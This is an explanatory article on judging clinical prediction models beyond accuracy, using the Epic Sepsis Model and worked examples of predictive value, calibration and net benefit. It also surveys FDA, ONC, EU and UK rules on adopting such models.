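# What a clinical prediction model must show, beyond accuracy, before it is adopted

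## What a clinical prediction model does, and what accuracy leaves out

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses data about a patient to estimate their risk of a present or future condition. Some models estimate the chance that a patient already has an undiagnosed disease, while others estimate the chance of a future event, such as a return to hospital within 30 days. *How Outcome Prediction Could Aid Clinical Practice* (Clift, 2025) describes a model as a risk "engine" that processes predictors and produces an output for use in a decision. The engine can be a short equation or a large machine-learning system.

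Clinical decision support is a broader category than prediction models. It covers any software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision, and much of it makes no predictions. *The Value of Clinical Decision Support in Healthcare* (Schäfer, Lajmi and colleagues, 2025), a review whose authors mostly work for the diagnostics company Roche, includes programs that catch prescribing errors, help choose an antibiotic or prompt a doctor to complete the notes. A prediction model becomes decision support once its output reaches someone with a decision to make.

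Sepsis shows why hospitals want such predictions. It is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs in responding to an infection. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the odds of survival, but the early signs look like those of many other illnesses, and doctors can often be sure of the diagnosis only in hindsight. An alert a few hours before the diagnosis was obvious would be very useful.

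### From the patient's record to an alert

The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside the electronic health record sold by Epic Systems, a company with about 41% of the US inpatient market for such records. Every 15 minutes, the model computes a score from 0 to 100 for each adult patient from the age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications that staff have entered.

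The model's first version used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the products into a sum *s*, and converts *s* into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The second version draws on 66 features of the record and uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

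For a score to affect care, the hospital also has to set a decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which the software prompts the clinician to act. For the first version, Epic suggested a threshold score from five to eight, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose six.

### An invented hospital

Consider a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year. Of these patients, 500 deteriorate, meaning here that they die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care. The hospital has a model that estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating, and an alert appears when the estimate reaches 10%. Over a year the results look like this:

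| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 300 | 950 | 1,250 |
| No alert | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event for whom the alert fires, here 300 of 500, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event for whom it does not fire, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. Both figures group patients by whether they had the event, which nobody on the ward knows yet when an alert fires. A nurse looking at an alert needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 300 of 1,250, or 24%.

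People tend to find that last number surprisingly low. A specificity of 90% sounds strict, and yet there are about three false alerts for every true one. The reason is that the 10% error rate applies to 9,500 people while the 60% success rate applies to only 500. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

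where prevalence is the share of patients who have the event. For the invented hospital this gives 0.03 / 0.125, or 24% again. If only 250 patients a year deteriorated and the other two rates stayed the same, there would be 150 true alerts and 975 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 13%. So a model can move to a healthier population, keep its sensitivity and specificity, and still become much more of a nuisance.

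Real figures are close to the invented ones. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second Epic model on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area without showing its scores to clinicians. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the hospitalizations. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 14.5% of its alerts were correct.

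Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is close to useless for events this rare. The invented hospital's model classifies 8,850 of 10,000 patients correctly, or 88.5%. A program that never raised an alert would help nobody, yet it would classify 95% correctly.

The 10% threshold is consistent with 24% of alerts being right, because 10% is the *lowest* risk that sets off an alert. The flagged group also includes patients at 20% or 50% risk, and if the model's estimates are sound, the average risk across the group is 24%.

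Raising a model's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second Epic model at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, again without showing anyone the scores. With the threshold at a score of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but it flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11% of those flags were correct. At a stricter threshold that caught 60% of cases, 20% of flags were correct. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful it is to miss a patient compared with doing a needless check. A measure called net benefit expresses this trade-off as a number.

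### Ranking patients, and getting the risk right

Each threshold gives a different pair of sensitivity and specificity, so researchers usually summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random patient with the event gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so it measures the model's ability to rank patients, called discrimination. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect ranking. The invented hospital has 500 × 9,500 = 4.75 million pairs of one patient with the event and one without, and an AUROC of 0.80 would mean that the model ranks 3.8 million of them correctly.

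When a vendor or a news story calls a model "80% accurate", the figure is often an AUROC. An AUROC of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of alerts are right or that the model flags 80% of sick patients.

A good ranking also doesn't guarantee that the risks themselves are correct. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the event happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk will have the event. Suppose a software error halved every risk estimate at the invented hospital. The order of the patients would not change, so neither would the AUROC. But a patient whose true risk is 16% would now show 8%, which is below the threshold, so no alert would appear. The hospital would then miss more than its original 200 patients.

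*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guidance paper, repeats a description of calibration as the "Achilles heel" of predictive analytics, because miscalibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment. Researchers have still often skipped checking calibration. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a systematic review of scores much like the invented hospital's, found that 82% of the articles that tested a score on new patients reported discrimination, but only 18% reported calibration.

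The distinction matters in practice for Epic's sepsis score. The score runs from 0 to 100, like a percentage, but Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A hospital that wanted to alert at a true risk of 10% would first have to use data from its own patients to work out which score corresponded to that risk.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021 and since

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients from a hospital that had no part in the model's development. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations. The model generated alerts for 18% of patients but still missed 67% of those who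 developed sepsis. Malcom reported in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that 12% of alerts were right, so staff would have to examine eight patients to find one case even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

In the same account, Singh attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined during development. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way is trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was clinically unhelpful. Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment.

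A later Michigan study supports Singh's reading. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the same version of the model in three ways. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they kept only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also removed predictions made after staff had begun to test or treat for sepsis. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from data in the record that reflected doctors' own suspicion of sepsis.

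Results also varied considerably between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

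These numbers are for a model that Epic has since replaced, though not everywhere. Epic released the second version in 2022, designed it to address the earlier criticisms, and lets hospitals tune it on their own past patients. An Epic spokesperson made this point about the meta-analysis in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The point is fair for sepsis, since all three pooled studies tested the old model.

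The second version of the model is clearly better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model locally. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. For predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, it was 0.80 to 0.90. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, specificity was 83% to 96%, and 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the first.

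Even the good figures depend on which scores a study counts. Studies usually give each patient a single score, the highest before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. Clinicians can't do this at the bedside because they don't know when sepsis will begin. When Tuttle and colleagues used one score per patient for their Boston patients, the AUROC was 0.86. When they used hourly scores and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. They used the model without local tuning, which probably explains some of the weak performance. The four-system study found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.86 over a four-hour horizon.

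### What the invented hospital still does not know

Suppose the invented hospital's table is a vendor's forecast, and a committee has to decide whether to switch the alert on. The committee must first judge whether the forecast will hold on the hospital's own data. It has reason to doubt this, because results vary between sites and records have gaps. The second Epic model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, which affected 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

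Accuracy also leaves open whether staff at the bedside can judge the model's output or can only obey or ignore it. When a nurse sees an alert for a patient who looks well, the alert will be wrong about three times in four. The nurse can't tell from the score whether this alert is wrong, and a model that combines dozens of features through hundreds of small trees is hard to check by eye.

For a prediction to help patients, someone also has to act on it. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reported an 18% reduction in mortality when a New Jersey hospital group sent alerts from Epic's deterioration score straight to the teams that attend emergencies on the wards. That result reflects both the score and the teams' response, but the score's AUROC would be the same if nobody read the alerts.

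Whether patients benefit is a separate question. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that Epic has cited a 44% reduction in the odds of death from sepsis with its first model. The figure comes from comparing patients before and after the alert was introduced. Dutta and colleagues consider it open to serious bias because the study identified cases through billing codes, and a hospital watching for sepsis will record more mild cases, which makes survival look better. The four-system study of the second model was not designed to measure deaths.

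Finally, the 1,250 alerts take up staff time, and the 950 false ones can lead to blood tests, antibiotics or intensive care that patients don't need. The benefit depends on how many of the 300 correctly flagged patients staff would have caught anyway. That number may be large. In 85% of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues examined, clinicians had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

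## What regulators and hospitals ask for before adoption

Before the hypothetical hospital's committee tests anything, it should find out what evidence the law requires the vendor to produce. The hospital can build on a regulator's review of the model if there is one; otherwise it has to check the vendor's forecast itself. The rules depend on the country, the model's purpose, the data it uses and how quickly its users have to act.

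### When decision support is a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The maker of a risk-predicting device normally needs the agency's permission to sell it, most often by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some decision support. The agency explains how it reads the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

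1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
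4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

FDA's rules on inputs are fairly concrete. A potassium result in the patient's record is medical information, but software that calculates the potassium level from the instrument's electrical signal is a device. One blood glucose result is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Vital signs matter most for a ward model, and FDA now states in its 2026 guidance that measurements taken at separate moments, such as routine vital signs, generally do not form a pattern by themselves. A model that reads the blood pressures nurses enter on their rounds would therefore probably pass the rules on inputs, but one that analyzes the trace from a bedside heart monitor would not.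 FDA acknowledges a continuum between these cases, so a vendor whose model takes in readings every few minutes can't be sure whether it passes.

Independent review is a harder requirement for a prediction model to meet, because a doctor has to be able to see why the software recommends something, not just a score, and reach their own view. The 2022 version of the guidance asked for a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the studies that validated it, as well as information about the individual patient's inputs, including any that were missing or unexpected. The maker of a five-variable equation can supply all of this on one page, and a doctor could redo the calculation by hand. The maker of a model like Epic's second sepsis model can list its 66 features and report how well it performed, but no doctor will work through its decision trees to check a score.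 Researchers disagree about whether a separately generated explanation of the score would be an adequate substitute.

Exemption under the statute also depends on what the maker intends the software to enable. A product can qualify because its design and labeling let a doctor review the reasoning, even if doctors at a particular hospital never do so. A hospital therefore can't treat exempt status as a sign that its staff will catch the model's mistakes.

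### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA issued its revised guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with another version on January 29. As the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out, the guidance is not binding and the underlying statute has not changed. The agency now applies the statute differently.

The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 FDA said that a risk score for a specific disease was too specific to count as supporting a recommendation, which put most clinical prediction models outside the exemption. The agency still holds that software giving a specific output or directive does not qualify. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion", which means that the software is still legally a device but the agency does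 not plan to enforce the device requirements against it.

FDA also changed its reason for objecting to software for urgent decisions. It used to treat such software as failing the criterion on supporting recommendations, but it now treats urgency as a reason to doubt that a doctor can review the basis of the output. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, argues that the overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged and that FDA still has not explained which decisions are "time-critical". Commentators in The National Law Review add that the agency will consider how automated the software is. They also found a passage that still applies the old reasoning, possibly by oversight.

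Two examples in the guidance illustrate this. One program estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and BNP, a blood test used to detect strain on the heart. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against it. A second program has the same functions, and can use the same inputs and mathematics, but predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. FDA treats it as a device under active oversight. A doctor given a long-term risk has time to check the inputs, look up the guideline and disagree, while a doctor warned about the next 24 hours may have to act before doing so.

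The long-term program is exempt in practice, but only under a policy that FDA could change without Congress. Software that lists the published treatment options for a diagnosis already in the record, with a link to the guideline, has a more secure exemption because it fits the statute itself. It uses ordinary medical information and offers options to a professional who can check each one against its source.

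The invented hospital's alerts are useful only if someone responds soon, so its model looks much more like the 24-hour program and is probably a device under FDA's reasoning. The committee should ask the vendor to state in writing whether FDA has cleared the model and, if not, which reading of the four criteria the vendor relies on, because FDA has never reviewed plenty of the software in this area. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the latest federal changes, notes that many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the agency's device review.

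By the end of 2025, FDA had authorized more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices, but randomized trials supported fewer than 2% of the cleared ones, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). FDA examines no evidence for exempt tools before they reach hospitals.

### The 31 disclosures, and the rule that removes them

For a short period, another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), covered part of this gap. ONC runs the program that certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but the large vendors seek it because hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. This allowed ONC to impose conditions on prediction tools that FDA never reviewed.

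In 2012 the office began requiring certified decision support to display its source or a citation (ASTP/ONC, 2025). A citation suits a reminder drawn from a published guideline, but users can learn little from one about a model trained on millions of records. The office therefore revised the requirements in a rule called HTI-1 (ONC, 2024). From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. The office called this information an AI model card.

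The attributes covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits. They also covered its training data, how its developer had validated it, how well it performed, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools. If such a card had existed when hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model, a careful reader might have asked much earlier how the company had defined sepsis.

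HTI-1 required disclosure but set no minimum for performance. A developer could report a poor AUROC and still comply. For some attributes, including validation on outside data, the developer could state that no information was available. That entry would still have been useful to a purchasing committee, which could ask the vendor why nobody had done the test.

In December 2025 the office proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule removes 14, revises seven and leaves 39 intact, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The revised criterion on decision support no longer requires the source attributes for predictive tools or the risk management that went with them.

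ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, except for three amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress, gives the main effective date as December 28, 2026, and Nonalgorithmic confirms that the disclosures end on that date. The requirement remains in the regulations until then, and a hospital that uses certified software would be sensible to save a copy of every model card it can open.

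According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it first proposed the change, according to *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* by the law firm Reed Smith.

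A large majority of the public comments on the issue opposed removing the card requirement. Some commenters accepted that few clinicians read the cards, but said the cards were mainly for the people who buy software, govern its use and investigate when something goes wrong. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) described the requirement as a response to the spread of automated decision tools trained on health records. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement.

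The commenters have the stronger argument. A committee deciding whether to switch on an alert needs a description of the model's training data, but perhaps only once, so usage counts from the wards would barely reflect that use. Few people opened these descriptions at the bedside, which is unsurprising because a nurse responding to an alert has no use for them. The point about cost is harder to assess because the government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the entire rule, including many criteria unrelated to prediction.

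Leaving safety to FDA works only for tools that FDA reviews. For other tools, Nonalgorithmic argues, the nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act is now the only federal minimum standard. Under that rule, hospitals that take federal money must make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the decision tools they use. The rule does not require vendors to hand over anything, and it does not address a model that performs equally badly for everyone.

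A hospital can still get the same information by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update of the model. For the invented hospital, the most useful items would be the vendor's exact definition of deterioration, the hospitals and years the training data came from, and the results, including calibration, at hospitals that played no part in development. The vendor should also explain how the model handles missing laboratory results. A large hospital group can probably insist on such terms, but a small hospital buying a standard product may have to take what the vendor offers.

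### The European Union

European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. The EU's Medical Device Regulation normally treats software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, and an independent assessor, called a notified body, usually has to examine it before sale. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes any AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs that outside assessment. A European version of the invented hospital's model would almost certainly be classed as high-risk.

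The Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system. No hospital's records are complete, so in practice the developer has to identify the gaps and likely biases and address them. A model trained only at large teaching hospitals would need some justification before a small rural hospital could rely on it.

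The transparency duty requires the developer to design the system so that the organization using it can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions covering the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and how the developer measured it, foreseeable risks and, where relevant, performance for particular groups of patients. Much of this overlaps with the information American developers will soon be free to leave out. A US hospital whose vendor also sells in Europe could ask for the European documents.

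The product must also be designed for human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override or ignore its output, and stop it. The Act specifically requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Having a clinician look at each alert is therefore not enough if the clinician always accepts it.

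The Act also requires hospitals to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system in use and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that controls the data going into a system must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The invented hospital could not hold the vendor responsible for every bad prediction if its own laboratory feed had been failing for weeks.

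None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as the triage of emergency patients. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than the original law provided. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation is the main law governing a model like the invented hospital's, and it already requires a clinical evaluation. A five-year contract signed today would run past both dates, so a European hospital should ask the vendor now how it plans to comply.

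### The United Kingdom

Britain is still deciding how to regulate AI in healthcare. On September 10, 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices there, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. The commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, write that any technology must be shown to be worthwhile, which takes evidence of benefits, safety and "downstream consequences". This is a wider standard than accuracy. In the commission's consultations, people mostly debated how health services should use AI, not whether they should. They wanted faster, more personal services and clear accountability.

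The report's recommendations have three themes: regulation in proportion to risk over a product's whole life, shared responsibility for managing AI safely across the health system, and transparency. One recommendation is staged authorization, in which a regulator first permits limited use of a product and then widens the permission as evidence from real patients accumulates.

A staged scheme suits prediction models rather well. A single decision before launch has to rest on data from a few hospitals, and the record of Epic's sepsis models suggests that results may be quite different elsewhere. Staging would let the regulator see some of that variation before thousands of patients depended on the model. But it would also expose the first patients to a less proven product, and it would work only if hospitals collected usable data and the regulator was willing to halt a product that performed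 poorly. These are recommendations for a future framework, so a British hospital can't yet rely on them when choosing a model.

### What American hospitals check for themselves

Many tools get little federal review, so much of the checking in the United States falls to hospitals. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its partner was the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organizations. The two organizations ask hospitals to set up formal governance for AI, assess risk and bias, monitor quality after launch and train staff. They also ask hospitals to protect patients' privacy, secure the data, tell patients where appropriate that AI is involved, and report safety problems confidentially.

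The guidance's most useful advice for a committee choosing a model is to ask the vendor how the developer tested the tool, whether the test population resembled the hospital's own patients, and what the developer knows about bias. The model cards contained similar information. The guidance does not set a minimum AUROC or a maximum number of false alerts, which is reasonable for a document that covers everything from billing software to sepsis alerts. A hospital that follows every recommendation would therefore still have to decide for itself whether 950 false alerts a year are too many.

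In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their electronic health records, up from 66% in 2023. These figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey. The most common use was predicting inpatients' course or risks, which is what the invented hospital wants to do.

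Among the hospitals that used such models in 2024, the answers about checking were as follows:

| Check | Did it for all or most models | Did it for some or a few | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The survey's overall totals are higher, at 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring, because they include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. The monitoring total is one point higher than the sum of the first two columns because of rounding. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

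The last column is the most worrying because about one in seven hospitals did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and about one in five did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias. Very few said they did no checking. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know, the results of any check probably aren't reaching the people who decide whether to keep an alert running. Split responsibility may be part of the cause, since 74% of hospitals said that several groups or officials were accountable for evaluation.

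These percentages probably make practice look better than it is. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and keener hospitals were probably more likely to reply. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by characteristics such as size and ownership, but this can't fully correct for that bias. The hospitals also described their own work, so a hospital could say it had evaluated accuracy whether it had calculated an AUROC once or tested calibration in every patient group.

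The survey closed in September 2024, a few months before the model card requirement took effect, so it shows what hospitals did without the cards. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 80% used models from the developer of their health record, and the disclosure rule covered these models. Among hospitals on the market-leading record system, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals on other systems.

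Adoption and testing also depend on a hospital's resources. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Small, rural and independent hospitals that did use it were less likely to test their models locally for accuracy and bias. The loss of the federal disclosures will affect these hospitals most, because they have fewer analysts to repeat a vendor's tests and less power to demand the results in a contract.

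## Measuring whether predictions would improve decisions

A hospital can test a model before any nurse sees an alert by running it on past patients' records and comparing the predicted risks with what happened. The invented hospital could do this with last year's 10,000 admissions. Only a trial can show that patients do better, but the records can show whether acting on the alerts would have been a sensible policy, and they can rule out a bad model without the expense of a trial.

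Past records come from patients whom staff were already treating. If a doctor rescued someone the model had rated at high risk, that patient appears in the data as a false alarm. Clift calls the general problem "treatment drop-in", where patients receive treatment between the prediction and the outcome. The hospital is therefore measuring risk under its existing care, and some alerts that look false were probably right.

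### Reading a calibration plot

To check calibration, an analyst plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis against the observed share of patients with the event on the vertical axis. The simplest version sorts patients by predicted risk into ten groups of equal size and shows one point for each group. If a group of 1,000 patients has an average predicted risk of 10% and 100 of them have the event, its point lies on the diagonal, where prediction and outcome agree. The model overestimates risk where points fall below the diagonal and underestimates it where they fall above. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a smooth curve instead in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, because a group can contain patients with different risks.

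Suppose the calibration curve at the invented hospital runs below the diagonal, and patients whose displayed risk is 12% deteriorate only 6% of the time. By setting its threshold at 10%, the hospital has decided that a 6% risk doesn't justify an urgent review. These patients get one anyway, perhaps with blood tests and interrupted sleep, because the screen shows 12%.

Van Calster and colleagues found the opposite error when they tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant, on 894 women who were not in its development data. The AUROC was 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted, and the calibration curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal. The ratio of observed to expected events, here 1.23, is the quickest check on whether risks are too high or too low overall. A calibration slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too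 extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is about right, so its main fault was that its risks were too low overall.

That fault is fairly easy to repair. An analyst can use data from local patients to fit a small logistic regression that corrects the model's predicted risks. The correction doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't improve a poor ranking.

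Single-number summaries of calibration need careful interpretation. For the second Epic model, Dutta and colleagues reported an average gap of 5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk when they read the scores as percentages. That gap is larger than the proportion of encounters that involved sepsis, which was only 2.9%, and they describe the calibration as relatively poor. Significance tests are worse, because a trivial error will be significant in a large study and a serious one can be missed in a small study. Early advice was to have at least 100 to 200 patients with the event before judging a model, and the invented hospital has 500 such patients a year.

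### From a threshold to net benefit

Even when a model's predicted risks are correct, acting on them may do more harm than good. By choosing a risk threshold for review, a hospital implicitly judges how bad it is to miss a patient compared with reviewing one needlessly.

Let *B* be the benefit of responding to a patient who would otherwise deteriorate, and *H* the harm of responding to one who would not. For a patient with risk *p*, the expected benefit of responding is *p* × *B* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. The threshold *pt* is the risk at which a clinician has no reason to prefer either course, so there the two are equal:

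*pt* × *B* = (1 − *pt*) × *H*, and therefore *H*/*B* = *pt*/(1 − *pt*).

At a threshold of 10%, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, so the hospital accepts up to nine needless reviews for each patient it correctly finds. A threshold can also be calculated from the ratio of harms. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, which gives a threshold of 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

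Now take *n* patients, with *TP* true alerts and *FP* false ones. Acting on all the alerts produces a total of *TP* × *B* − *FP* × *H*. Dividing by *n* gives the average per patient, and dividing by *B* puts the answer in units of true positives. The result is the net benefit:

NB = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *pt*/(1 − *pt*).

For the invented hospital at its 10% threshold, the three basic policies come out as follows:

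| Policy | True positives per patient | False positives per patient | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 0.030 | 0.095 | 0.030 − 0.095 × 0.111 = 0.019 |
| Flag everyone | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.050 − 0.950 × 0.111 = −0.056 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.019 is equivalent to finding about 19 deteriorating patients per 1,000 admissions with no false alerts. The highest possible value is 0.050, the share of patients who deteriorate. The model therefore achieves a little under 40% of the maximum net benefit, and its net benefit is clearly higher than that of flagging everyone or flagging no one.

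### Decision curves and the choice of thresholds

Clinicians will disagree about the 10%. A decision curve deals with this by plotting net benefit against every threshold that a reasonable person might choose, with one line for each policy. Suppose the invented hospital's records give these results at two further thresholds:

| Threshold | True alerts | False alerts | Net benefit of model | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
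|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 2,400 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 300 | 950 | 0.019 | −0.056 |
| 20% | 150 | 250 | 0.009 | −0.188 |

Flagging no one has a net benefit of zero at every threshold. The model has the highest value in every row, so doctors who disagree about the threshold can still agree that the model is better than flagging everyone or no one. If the lines crossed somewhere in the range, whether the model was better would depend on whose threshold was right. In that case, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, would call the model's benefit unproven or limit its use to settings where a particular range of preferences applies.

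The table also shows how miscalibration can reduce net benefit. If the software doubled every risk, everyone with a true risk of 5% or more would set off the 10% alert. The hospital would get 2,800 alerts, 400 of them correct. Sensitivity would rise from 60% to 80%, which a salesperson could present as an improvement. But the hospital still weighs the harm of nine false alerts as equal to the benefit of one correct alert, so its net benefit would fall from 0.019 to 0.040 − 0.240 × 0.111, or 0.013.

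Miscalibration can make a model worse than having none. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that did worse than giving a biopsy to every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated risk. But a miscalibrated model can still be useful. ADNEX also underestimated risk, yet it did better than both default policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

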